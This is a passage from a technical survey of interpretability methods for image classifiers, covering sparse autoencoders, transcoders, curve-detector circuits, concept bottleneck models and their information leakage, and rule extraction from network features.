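The either-or rule can give false matches when a concept needs an AND. Klotz and colleagues motivate the rule with "striped belly", which might split into an item for stripes and an item for bellies. Since either item is enough, a bird with a striped back and a plain belly would count as a match. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out what ANDs can achieve in the basic type of autoencoder, where each item is active on one side of a flat boundary. If pictures with the concept have the values 1 and 3 on a line, and a picture without it has the value 2, every AND of items that is active at 1 and 3 is also active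 at 2, however large the dictionary is. The paper also shows why searching for an item and naming it can give different answers. An item may be active for every tiger, so a search for "tiger" finds it, but if it is active for cars as well, "tiger" is the wrong name.

An item may also match an attribute only because of which photographs were collected. If most birds with striped bellies were photographed among reeds, an item for reeds will match "striped belly". Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as its belly pattern, while keeping its pose and background. They also removed single objects from photographs of everyday scenes, and people checked the results. If a belly changes from plain to striped, the "striped" items should switch on and the "plain" items should switch off. The score adds one point for each correct switch and subtracts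 one for each switch in the wrong direction, so the average for birds lies between −2 and 2.

Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on this test. Older measures distinguished them less well from trained ones. A popular score for whether items have a single meaning hardly differed between the two, and the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on a measure of preserved neighbourhoods. For one common type of autoencoder, the match with the bird labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 items, but the response to edited pictures peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The extra items were evidently responding to something that accompanies the attributes in real photographs. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

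This is the best available evidence that some items mean what their names suggest. But the edits test only whether an item changes with an attribute, and the experiment includes no classifier whose predictions could depend on the item.

### Is every direction a concept?

Researchers usually expect readable items because of the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network's activation vectors are sums of many nearly perpendicular directions, each corresponding to a concept people understand. Training a sparse autoencoder encourages sums of few items, but it does not encourage items that people can understand.

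In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested whether the two parts go together. They cut each picture into a 4 by 4 grid and had one model describe every square in words. A language model then read the descriptions for five highly activating pictures, along with the item's activations, and guessed the concept. It used that guess to predict the item's activation for each square of ten further pictures, five highly activating and five random. The item's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Shuffling the descriptions reduced the average score from 0.35 to −0.01, so the method depends on what the squares show.

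They trained three types of autoencoder on three image models and three picture collections, which makes nine combinations per type:

| Type of autoencoder | Items active | Variation that the copy captures | Closest pair of items (0 = perpendicular, 1 = same line) | Average naming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 93–99% | 0.21–0.31 | 0.26 |
| Top K | 20% | 90–99% | 0.75–1.00 | 0.08 |
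| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.84–0.99 | 0.35 |

All three types reconstruct the activations well, but their naming scores differ by a factor of more than four. The type with the best naming scores has pairs of dictionary items that are far from perpendicular. Across all 27 combinations, the naming score did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures. Accurate reconstruction and good results on the other usual measures are therefore poor evidence that people can interpret the items.

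It is harder to tell whether the hypothesis itself fails. A low score can come from vague descriptions of the squares, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison with people was also small. Sixteen participants interpreted two items, "branches" and "water", and on 14 pictures their scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's, with a confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The standard autoencoders are hardly sparse, since half their items are active at once. The closeness of their nearest pair is also the same for all three collections, at 0.3146 with one image model and 0.2111 with both of the others. Dictionaries that had learned from different pictures would not normally agree to four decimal places. These may have stayed near their random starting values, and random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

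Random dictionaries can do almost as well as trained ones on some tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with randomized ones, much as researchers test saliency maps by scrambling the network. On a language model, an autoencoder whose random dictionary stayed frozen captured only 43% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% after full training. Yet its best single items predicted known properties almost as well, scoring 0.67 against 0.72. The study also compared trained and random autoencoders on four layers of CLIP, using the ImageNet pictures that activated their items. Some trained items in two of the layers had clearer meanings, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference from random items was not always sharp. Klotz and colleagues found a clear difference on CLIP when they used labels and edited pictures, so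 looking through activating pictures, which is how most people name items, is probably the weaker test.

### Replacing part of the computation

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not how the network computes the next ones. A transcoder imitates a piece of the computation. In a vision transformer, each layer contains an MLP block, which processes every token separately. A transcoder receives the block's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few dictionary items. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, let the items of all earlier layers contribute as well:

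ŷ_j = z₁W₁→j + z₂W₂→j + … + z_jW_j→j

Here ŷ_j is the predicted output of the block in layer j, z_i contains the active items of layer i, and W_i→j holds the directions that those items add in layer j. The sum shows how much each earlier layer contributed.

Transcoders that imitate a model's blocks well can replace them. On 100 ImageNet classes, a CLIP model was right 80.4% of the time. Accuracy was 80.9% when transcoders replaced the blocks in all twelve layers for the classification token alone. It fell to 68.9% when they also processed the patches, because small errors in early layers accumulated. Replacing the blocks in only the last five layers, for all tokens, left accuracy at 80.4%.

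Chatzoudis and colleagues also deleted the highest-scoring layer's contribution to the sum for the final layer, and accuracy fell from 80.5% to 74.9%. When they kept only the four highest-scoring layers, accuracy was 80.6%. This is evidence that the classifier uses those layers, but it doesn't show which concepts it uses. The items in the sum have not been named yet, and the attention layers are unchanged.

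### Curve detectors rewritten by hand

Researchers came closest to a readable algorithm on pixels with the curve detectors of InceptionV1. These are ten neurons in an early layer that each respond to curves bending in a particular direction. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues read the network's weights to trace how it detects these curves (*Curve Circuits*, 2021).

The first layer contains filters for edges at various angles. The next layers combine the edges into lines and rough curves. A curve detector then gives positive weights to lines that lie along its arc at the right angle, and negative weights to lines and curves that fit an arc bending the other way. A person with a pencil could follow the same instructions: look for a short line at this angle here, a slightly more tilted one next to it, and so on.

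To check their understanding, Cammarata and colleagues wrote a small program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to these instructions, with no training. The hand-written network has hundreds of neurons in five layers. They showed it and the trained network artificial curves of many sizes and orientations, and the hand-written detectors responded approximately as the learned ones did. This is much stronger evidence of understanding than a label, because someone who had misunderstood the neurons could have labelled them "curve" but could hardly have rebuilt them.

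Curves were arguably an easy choice, since biologists had already found curve detectors in animals' brains. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* instead describes fifteen neurons that nobody had predicted. They respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, as at the edge of a furry animal in front of a blurred background.

Still, the work covers very little of the network. The ten curve detectors are among 480 channels in their layer, and the main layers of InceptionV1 have about 5,800 channels in total. *Curve Detectors* acknowledges that not every neuron is meaningful. Researchers who later applied sparse autoencoders to these early layers found curve detectors that nobody had seen among the single neurons, so even the account of curves was incomplete. Explaining why InceptionV1 labels a picture "zebra" would require the same kind of analysis for all the later layers, where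 many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

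## Classifiers that predict through named concepts

Someone who already knows which concepts matter can build them into a classifier instead of searching for them afterwards. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from the picture and then predicts the class from those alone. The idea is older than today's networks, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a simple recipe for applying it to almost any of them. One layer gets as many activations as there are concepts, and training pushes each activation to match one concept. The classifier then has the form

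class = f(g(x))

where g is a neural network that turns the picture x into concept scores, and f is a much smaller model that turns the scores into a class. For birds, f was a weighted sum (short logical rules can take its place).

Suppose species A gets 2 × "red wing" + 3 × "black head" points and species B gets 3 × "red wing" points. If g scores a photograph 0.9 for "red wing" and 0.2 for "black head", A has 2.4 points and B has 2.7, so the model predicts B. A birdwatcher who sees that the head is black can change 0.2 to 1. A then has 4.8 points, so the model predicts A. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. People can't correct an ordinary network this way, because nobody knows which of its activations to change.

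### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the class from the true concepts.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included.
- **Joint:** both parts learn together by minimising (class error) + λ × (concept error).

With a very small λ, the joint model is close to an ordinary network that can use its "concept" activations however it likes.

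The researchers used 112 yes-or-no attributes for the CUB birds and ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, for 36,369 knee X-rays. The X-ray models predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, so the table gives their typical error (root mean square) in grades:

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Error in X-ray grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
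| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Koh and colleagues also used linear classifiers to predict the bird concepts from the activations of the ordinary network, already trained, and these classifiers got 9.3% of the concepts wrong.

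The bottleneck also gave some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rate in predicting species was 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the joint model. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears on many backgrounds, and the background predicts it less well than it predicts the species.

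Interventions worked best on the X-rays, where correcting two of the ten findings cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A program made these corrections by copying the true values from the data set, so no radiologist took part. The bird results are even more optimistic, because they rest on the assumptions that people never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

Correcting all the concepts helped independent models most, because their f had learned from true concepts. In one joint X-ray model with a small λ, putting in the correct findings made the predictions slightly worse, which should not happen if each score measures the finding it is named after.

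### Doing without hand-labelled concepts

Few image datasets come with 112 labelled attributes. In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced post-hoc bottlenecks, which leave a trained network unchanged and measure its activations along concept directions. These directions come from a separate labelled dataset, as in TCAV, or from CLIP's vectors for words. Only the weights in the final sum have to be trained for the new task.

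Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, also automated the choice of concepts:

1. For every class, they ask the language model GPT-3 for the features that identify it, the things usually seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. A program deletes long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts too close to a class name and concepts that CLIP hardly finds in the training pictures.
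3. Each remaining concept gets a weighted sum of the network's activations, trained to rise and fall with CLIP's score for that concept.
4. The program drops concepts that it could not imitate well, and a final layer learns the classes using only 25 to 35 concepts for each.

This model was the first concept bottleneck for all of ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts. It labelled 71.95% of the pictures correctly, against 76.13% for the ordinary network. The question about surroundings produces concepts like water for a boat, so the model can use a shortcut as one of its named concepts.

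Methods from 2026 go further and try to rebuild the picture's whole vector out of concepts. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, first run a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's picture vectors. Language models describe the pictures that activate each item, turn the descriptions into candidate concepts and reject those that are invisible or concern only the background. A selection step keeps the concepts whose text vectors best reproduce the picture vectors. Each new picture then becomes

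picture vector ≈ w₁ × (vector for concept 1) + w₂ × (vector for concept 2) + …

with only a few non-zero amounts w. The method throws away whatever the sum fails to capture, and a linear layer classifies the rest.

Orthogonal matching pursuit, a common algorithm for finding the amounts, picks the concept that points most nearly in the same direction as the vector, fits its amount, and repeats the search on what is left over. This can produce a misleading description. Let "animal" be the direction (1, 0), "furry" (0, 1) and "vehicle" (0.8, 0.6), and let a cat's picture vector be (3, 2). The sensible description is 3 × animal + 2 × furry. But the vector lines up best with "vehicle" (its dot product is 3.6, against 3 for "animal" and 2 for "furry"), so the algorithm starts there and ends with 3.75 × vehicle − 0.25 × furry. This describes the cat as mostly vehicle, although the sum also equals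 (3, 2) exactly.

Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, prevent such answers with a tree of concepts. Their search starts at the top and can only move from a concept to one of its children, for example from "animal" to "mammal" to "cat". It keeps several candidate paths so that one early mistake does not ruin the result. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, it recovered the correct path more accurately than ordinary matching pursuit. However, the correct path follows from the class label, so a consistent path such as "animal, mammal, cat" doesn't identify what in the photograph looks like a cat.

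A classifier can also use concepts that have no names. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) has the network learn 50 concepts of its own and shows each through example pictures. Accuracy on birds was 74.0%, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary network, but users again have to work out what the concepts are. For example, one concept learned from digits seems to stand for the absence of the stroke that would close a circle.

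The loss of accuracy has almost vanished. These methods all use the same CLIP network, and the last row is a plain linear classifier on its vectors:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc bottleneck with CLIP concepts | 84.5% | 56.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 86.4% | 65.1% |
| Sparse decomposition (Gong and colleagues) | 88.6% | 70.0% |
| No bottleneck | 88.8% | 70.1% |

With a larger CLIP network, Gong and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 86.97% over eleven image collections, compared with 87.38% without the bottleneck. This is impressive if the concepts match their names, but accuracy alone can't show whether they do.

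### Leakage: when 0.91 and 0.95 both mean "red wing"

Leakage is information about the class that a concept score carries beyond what the named concept contains. For example, a model might give a "red wing" score of 0.91 to every picture of one red-winged species and 0.95 to every picture of another. A person would read both scores as meaning that the wing is red, but f, which predicts the species from the concept scores, can separate the two species perfectly with a threshold at 0.93. The difference of 0.04 might come from the bill, the background or anything else in the picture.

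Leakage can also explain how a correct intervention makes the prediction wrong. If a birdwatcher raises the score for a red wing from 0.91 to 1 because the wing really is red, the score passes the cutoff and the model switches to the wrong species.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to one concept. A model given only one finding, such as whether a knee has bone spurs, should grade arthritis poorly. Given the true value of a single finding, the error was between 0.59 and 0.80 grades, depending on the finding. Joint models, which were supposed to use only their prediction of that finding, had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, evidently because that one number also carried other information about the knee. Independent models had errors similar to those obtained with the true value.

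A measure from Parisini and colleagues puts a number on this. In the form that Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, give, it is

leakage = max(0, [I(predicted concept; y) − I(true concept; y)] / H(y))

Here y is the class, H(y) is the uncertainty about it in bits, and I is the number of bits by which knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. Take four equally common species, so that H(y) is 2 bits:

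| Species | Red wing? | Leaky score | Mistaken score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| B | Yes | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| C | No | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| D | No | 0.03 | 0.1 |

Knowing whether the wing is red halves the possibilities, which gives 1 bit of information. The leaky score gives 2 bits for A or B, which it identifies outright, and 1 bit for C or D, which it can't separate, so it gives 1.5 bits on average. The leakage is (1.5 − 1) / 2 = 0.25. If the model rounded its scores to 0 or 1, the leakage would be zero.

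The score in the last column is wrong for B and C and may track something like bill length, but it also provides exactly 1 bit, so its leakage is zero. The measure detects only surplus information, so it can't detect that a score has the wrong meaning.

Moreau and colleagues also measure leakage between concepts, which occurs when two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than the true ones do. In their jointly trained models for news articles with photographs, the two kinds of leakage tended to occur together, and poorly predicted concepts leaked more information about the class. To reduce leakage, they added a smooth version of the measure to the training loss. However, their "true" concept values came from CLIP and a text model, so they were comparing one program's scores with another's.

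### Scores that depend on the wrong part of the bird

A "wing pattern" score should depend on the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues found that saliency maps for this score highlighted the whole bird, and that maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened in both jointly and independently trained models, even on pictures where the concept predictions were right. The maps aren't strong evidence by themselves, because integrated gradients, one of the methods used, can outline the object even for a network with random weights.

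*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question for six kinds of bottleneck, using three image collections in which people had outlined the parts. It measured how much of each concept's positive Grad-CAM attribution fell inside the right outline. The share was 26% to 40% on birds, 11% to 17% on PartImageNet, a collection of objects with labelled parts, and only 6% to 7% on Pascal-Part, where the parts are smaller. Grad-CAM itself must account for some of the misplaced attribution, because its coarse grid can't confine a highlight to a part smaller than one cell. With guided Grad-CAM, the bird scores rose to between 53% and 68%, but that variant failed the scrambling test, so the higher scores are not good evidence that the concepts depend on the right parts.

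Testing with edited pictures avoids the problem with maps. Alshami and colleagues tested concept-based models on SUB, a set of synthetic bird images in which one attribute replaces another. The models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance, and correctly registered the old one as absent 50% to 61% of the time. Yet nearly all of them identified concepts with about 95% accuracy on ordinary bird photographs.

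The labels are probably the reason. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy bird attributes by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wing". All pictures of a species then have identical concept labels, even where the wing is hidden. A network can predict these labels perfectly by recognising the species from any clue and outputting its list of attributes, but that list is wrong for a bird with an unfamiliar combination. In such a network, the concept scores result from the classification, although the explanation presents them as its cause.

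### Random concepts can classify well

A concept bottleneck can be accurate even if its concepts are meaningless. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues replaced the concept directions of post-hoc bottlenecks with random ones in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with the same number of random directions, and the accuracy of the random bottlenecks approached that of the original network as more directions were added.

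A case with two activations, a₁ and a₂, shows why. Let two meaningless "concepts" be

c₁ = 2a₁ + a₂ and c₂ = a₁ − a₂

Since a₁ = (c₁ + c₂) / 3 and a₂ = (c₁ − 2c₂) / 3, the final layer can recover the originals and do whatever the original classifier did. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that m random concepts allow the same in larger networks whose activations lie in a flat m-dimensional subspace. Real activations seem to vary in far fewer ways than there are neurons, so a moderate number of concepts may be enough. This makes the near-perfect accuracy of sparse decomposition less reassuring. Gong and colleagues choose their concepts to reproduce the picture vectors, and a set that does so will classify well whatever its concepts are called.

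Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore ignore class accuracy and check whether each score matches its concept on the task's own pictures. They call this faithfulness, though in the terms used so far it is a question of shared meaning. It is separate from leakage. In the two score columns above, the score that is right about every wing leaks, while the one that is wrong about half the species does not.

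For the test they used artificial pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, where the true concepts and the correct rule for each of 36 classes are known. They kept the concept scores fixed and classified the pictures twice, once with a final layer trained on those scores and once with the correct rule:

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts right | Trained final layer | Correct rule |
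|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The third column is almost constant, so accuracy alone barely distinguishes these models. With the detector's labels, the correct rule does little better than a random guess, which would be right 2.8% of the time. The detector's 85% concept accuracy is also misleading. Each object has only one colour, one shape and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any picture, and a detector that rarely finds anything is right most of the time. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that it struggled to detect these concepts at all.

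Random labelling errors did little damage because they cancel out over many pictures, but systematic errors don't. If a program labels every picture containing water "boat", the model learns to treat water as a boat. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the network's activations, but this measure isn't enough by itself. The detector scored slightly better than CLIP on it, at 0.142 against 0.152, even though the correct rule failed almost completely on the detector's concepts.

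### The case for leaving some leakage in

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect to remove. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If the list omits "scales", a model restricted to it can't recognise reptiles properly. Unless the missing information reaches the classifier some other way, the model will be too inaccurate to use.

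He calls leakage benign when the extra information covers what the concepts leave out and each concept's own information stays in a known place, so that a person can change the concept without disturbing the rest. To encourage benign leakage, he adds a term to the training loss that penalises class errors made after all the listed concepts have been corrected. Training then favours models that respond properly to corrections.

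His main example uses the CUB birds with only 22 concepts. A model without leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3%, predicted the 22 concepts about equally well, and still improved when a program corrected those concepts. So leakage doesn't always make interventions ineffective, although some leaky models trained without the extra loss term hardly responded to corrections.

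Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that the hybrid uses concepts much as the strict model does. He compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models and found that 4.31 of them matched on average, compared with 4.45 for two strict models trained from different random starts. This is good evidence that the hybrid doesn't ignore its concepts. It is weaker evidence about the role of the 500 unnamed activations, whose weights may each be small but add up to a large total. Those activations must matter, because they account for an extra 26 percentage points of accuracy.

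He replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model explains no more and is far less accurate. This is a fair defence of the hybrid, because its final layer is linear and the score splits exactly into a named and an unnamed part. A program could report, for instance, that the named concepts supplied 3 of a species' 8 points. No such report is possible when the extra information is encoded in the decimals of the "red wing" score. He also sets aside the worry that leaked information may be a shortcut, arguing that every neural network has this problem. He is right, but people adopt a bottleneck partly in the hope of seeing shortcuts.

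### What CBM-Bench found when it compared the models

The choice is easiest to see in CBM-Bench's comparison of hard bottlenecks, which pass only a yes or no for each concept to the final layer, with soft ones, which pass richer representations such as scores:

| Collection | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
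| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and even a classifier that receives the true concepts is right only about 12% of the time. The soft models' accuracy of over 70% must therefore come mostly from information that isn't in the named concepts. This case supports both sides of the debate over leakage, because the model needs leakage to be useful, but that leakage means a list of parts explains very little of what the model does.

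Alshami and colleagues measured almost no leakage in hard models and more in soft ones. They report the average per concept, which can be small even when the concepts together leak a lot. With 158 equally common classes, the class entropy H(y) is about 7.3 bits, so a score that leaks 0.1 bits has a leakage of 0.1/7.3, or about 0.014. Forty such scores could together leak 4 bits, enough to narrow 158 classes down to about ten.

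They also introduce purity, a measure of whether each true concept has one predicted score of its own. The purity for a concept is its best agreement with any score minus its second-best. If the "red wing" label agrees 0.8 with the "red wing" score and 0.7 with the "red breast" score, the purity is 0.1. Hard models did better on this measure too. But if red wings and red breasts usually occur on the same birds, even a flawless model gets a low purity, so it makes sense to compare models only on the same collection.

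Alshami and colleagues add their scores for leakage, misplaced attribution and impurity to get an "intervention risk", which is higher for soft models. They calculate it without correcting any concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model leaks by design but still responds well to corrections, so testing corrections directly is safer.

Bottlenecks with discovered concepts have no true labels to compare with, and measures of whether a concept mixes several meanings can contradict each other. One measure uses a language model to describe the regions that activate a concept, then scores how varied the descriptions are. It ranked two systems based on sparse autoencoders among the worst. A new measure from Alshami and colleagues, which groups the regions by visual similarity, ranked the same two systems best. In a user study, both measures partly agreed with people's judgements, the visual one somewhat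 more.

### Checks by eye and checks that need labels

Some of these faults are visible to anyone with the picture and the model's output, and others appear only in labelled data:

| Question | What it takes to answer |
|---|---|
| Is a high-scoring concept in the picture? | A look, if the concept is visible and the viewer knows the term |
| Does the class depend on sensible concepts? | Reading the final weights, if there are few |
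| Does a correction move the prediction the right way? | Trying it on some pictures, or concept labels for an overall rate |
| Would random concepts do as well? | Class labels |
| Do the concept's training pictures resemble those of the task? | Unlabelled pictures of both kinds |
| Are the scores right across the collection? | Concept labels |
| Do the scores leak, and are they pure? | Concept labels, plus class labels for leakage |
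| Does a score depend on the named part? | Outlined parts, or pictures with one attribute edited |

People can catch obvious errors by looking at the concepts. Among the examples that Gong and colleagues print, basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and an ordinary mole have the same leading concept, a mix of brown, black and grey colours. A doctor would notice at once that this can't be what distinguishes them. Gong and colleagues also had 39 volunteers rate whether the concepts were visible, fitted the picture and had a causal link to the class. People can judge the first two by looking, but the ratings of the third measure only how plausible the link seems, because the volunteers couldn't see what the model used.

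The check on training pictures is the most practical one that needs no concept labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues train a simple classifier to tell the training pictures from the new ones using the network's activations, then compute 2 × (1 − 2 × its error rate). If the classifier can only guess, the result is 0. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the result is 1.8, and the concept directions probably don't carry over to the new pictures. In their experiments, this number correlated with the actual concept errors at more than 0.9. The check can't detect systematically wrong labels, since those may come from the task's own pictures.

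A single explanation doesn't reveal leakage, because concept scores of 0.91 and 0.95 look like the same answer. Anyone who can run the model can round its concept scores to 0 and 1 and classify the picture again. If the label changes, the prediction depended on the decimals, which may have reflected real uncertainty about a half-hidden wing or information unrelated to the wing.

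## Short rules and stated reasons built on learned concepts

Rounding a network's concept scores to 0 or 1 turns each picture into a row of yes/no facts, the kind of data from which CORELS learned its four-line list. Rules about pictures can then be short. For example, a room classifier might use the rule "if there is no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island, predict bathroom", whereas a model made of clauses on raw pixels needs thousands of conditions. Rounding also removes the scores' decimals, which can leak information about the class. But a neural network still has to detect whether there is a stove, and the rule doesn't explain how it does that.

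### From channels to rules with exceptions

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, replace everything after the last convolutional layer of a trained network with a list of rules:

1. They run the training pictures through the network and reduce each channel's grid of activations to one number, the square root of the sum of the squares.
2. They compare this number with a threshold for the channel, which is 0.6 × its mean over the training pictures + 0.7 × its standard deviation. The channel counts as 1 above the threshold and as 0 otherwise.
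3. A rule learner called FOLD-SE-M receives the resulting table, with one row per picture and one column per channel.
4. A labelling program names the channels that appear in the rules.

If a channel's values have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the threshold is 6 + 3.5 = 9.5. Pictures with values of 9.4 and 1 then produce the same fact, and most of the information is lost at this step.

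FOLD-SE-M learns rules with exceptions, such as "it flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin". Suppose "there is a bathtub" is true of 90 bathrooms and 10 bedrooms in the training data. If the user's settings allow that many errors, the learner keeps the condition. It then treats the 10 bedrooms as the cases to find and searches for something that separates them from the 90 bathrooms, perhaps a bed. The result is "bathroom if there is a bathtub, unless there is a bed". Padalkar and colleagues print one rule of this form: the room is a bathroom if there is no bed, there is a bathtub and exception 1 does not apply. A separate rule defines exception 1.

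As in the rearrest list, the order of the rules matters. "No refrigerator, stove or kitchen island" is also true of bedrooms and forests. The rule makes sense only if an earlier rule has classified the bedrooms and every picture shows one of a few kinds of room.

To name a channel, the program uses pictures with marked objects, as Network Dissection does. It takes the pictures that activate the channel most and measures how much of the highlighted area each object covers. It keeps every object that scores close enough to the top one, so if cabinets cover 50%, a door 40% and a drawer 10%, the channel may get the name "cabinets1 door1". Such a name shows that the channel responds to several things, but a rule that uses it is then about "cabinets or doors". The score also favours large objects, so a channel that responds to taps could be named "sink".

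*Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) adapts the method to transformers. Its system, NeSyViT, replaces the final classifier with a layer of 128 units whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The training loss has three terms. The first makes outputs similar for pictures of the same class and different for pictures of different classes. The second is an entropy penalty, which is 0.69 for an output of 0.5 but only 0.20 for 0.95. This pushes outputs toward 0 or 1, so rounding them at 0.5 changes little. The third keeps most units near 0. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules from the rounded outputs, and each unit is named after the object that overlaps most with its heatmaps.

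### What the rules cost in accuracy

Padalkar and colleagues started from ordinary networks with accuracies between 70% and 98% on seven sets of pictures. They produced far fewer rules than ERIC, an earlier system, and their rules were more accurate and agreed with the networks more often. But accuracy generally fell as the number of classes grew, because rounding then loses more information. The set with ten kinds of room was so difficult that they learned its rules only from the 10% of pictures in each class that the network classified most confidently.

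Training the network for rounding from the start reduces the loss of accuracy. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, cut the size of the rule sets by 53% on average and came within 3% of the original networks' accuracy. NeSyViT was 5.14% more accurate on average than the plain transformer. The two models differ in training loss as well as in the last layer, so the gain may not come from the rules.

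Padalkar and Gupta use the same loss to encourage each NeSyViT unit to be active mainly for pictures of one class, which makes it doubtful what the units mean. If unit 17 is active for nearly all bathrooms and little else, "bathroom if unit 17" is a short and accurate rule, but the network has already classified the picture before the rule is applied. The labelling program would probably name this unit "bathtub" or "toilet", because those are the objects in the pictures. A reader would then think the rule relies on detecting one of those objects, when it relies on the network's unexplained judgement about the whole room.

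*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the field's aim as translating neural representations into precise, executable rules. NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT translate only the last step. *NEUROLOGIC*, a 2026 paper on rule extraction, argues that earlier methods produce shallow, tree-like rules that miss the richer abstractions vision requires.

### Logic that a network can train

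A separate rule learner can't adjust the network that supplies its facts. pix2rule avoids the separation by building the logic from trainable layers in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which means an OR of several ANDs. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, extend this design. Each input x is +1 for true or −1 for false, and a unit computes

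y = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + β)

β = δ × (largest |w| − sum of all |w|)

The function tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. With δ = 1 the unit behaves like an AND, and with δ = −1 like an OR. Take three conditions with weights of 6, 6 and −6, where the negative weight stands for NOT. Then β is 6 − 18 = −12 for the AND and +12 for the OR:

| Conditions that hold | Weighted sum | AND, before tanh | OR, before tanh |
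|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 6 (true) | 30 (true) |
| 2 | 6 | −6 (false) | 18 (true) |
| 1 | −6 | −18 (false) | 6 (true) |
| 0 | −18 | −30 (false) | −6 (false) |

Unequal weights can make a unit give the wrong logical result. With weights of 6 and 1, the AND unit has β = −1, and if only the first condition holds, its value is 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, which counts as true. After training, Baugh and colleagues therefore delete the weights that hardly affect performance, retrain the rest, and set each of these to 6, −6 or zero. The remaining connections can then be written as rules.

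Having several classes causes another problem. If the values for three classes are −2, 1.5 and 3, an ordinary classifier picks the third with a probability of 81%, but in logic every positive value counts as true, so the bird belongs to two species. Baugh and colleagues add a temporary layer during training that makes a class true only if no other class is.

Their models performed about as well as ordinary neural networks on the 200 species of CUB birds, while FastLAS, a purely symbolic learner, failed with that many classes. But the models were given lists of bird attributes instead of photographs, and the clean-up used by Koh and colleagues had made those lists identical for all birds of a species. A table with one row per species could therefore do much of the classification. pix2rule learned from pictures, but Baugh and colleagues note that its developers tested it only on synthetic ones.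 These layers solve the problem of learning the rules, but it is still unclear whether the facts those rules need can be extracted from photographs.

### Degrees of similarity in pictures of the gut

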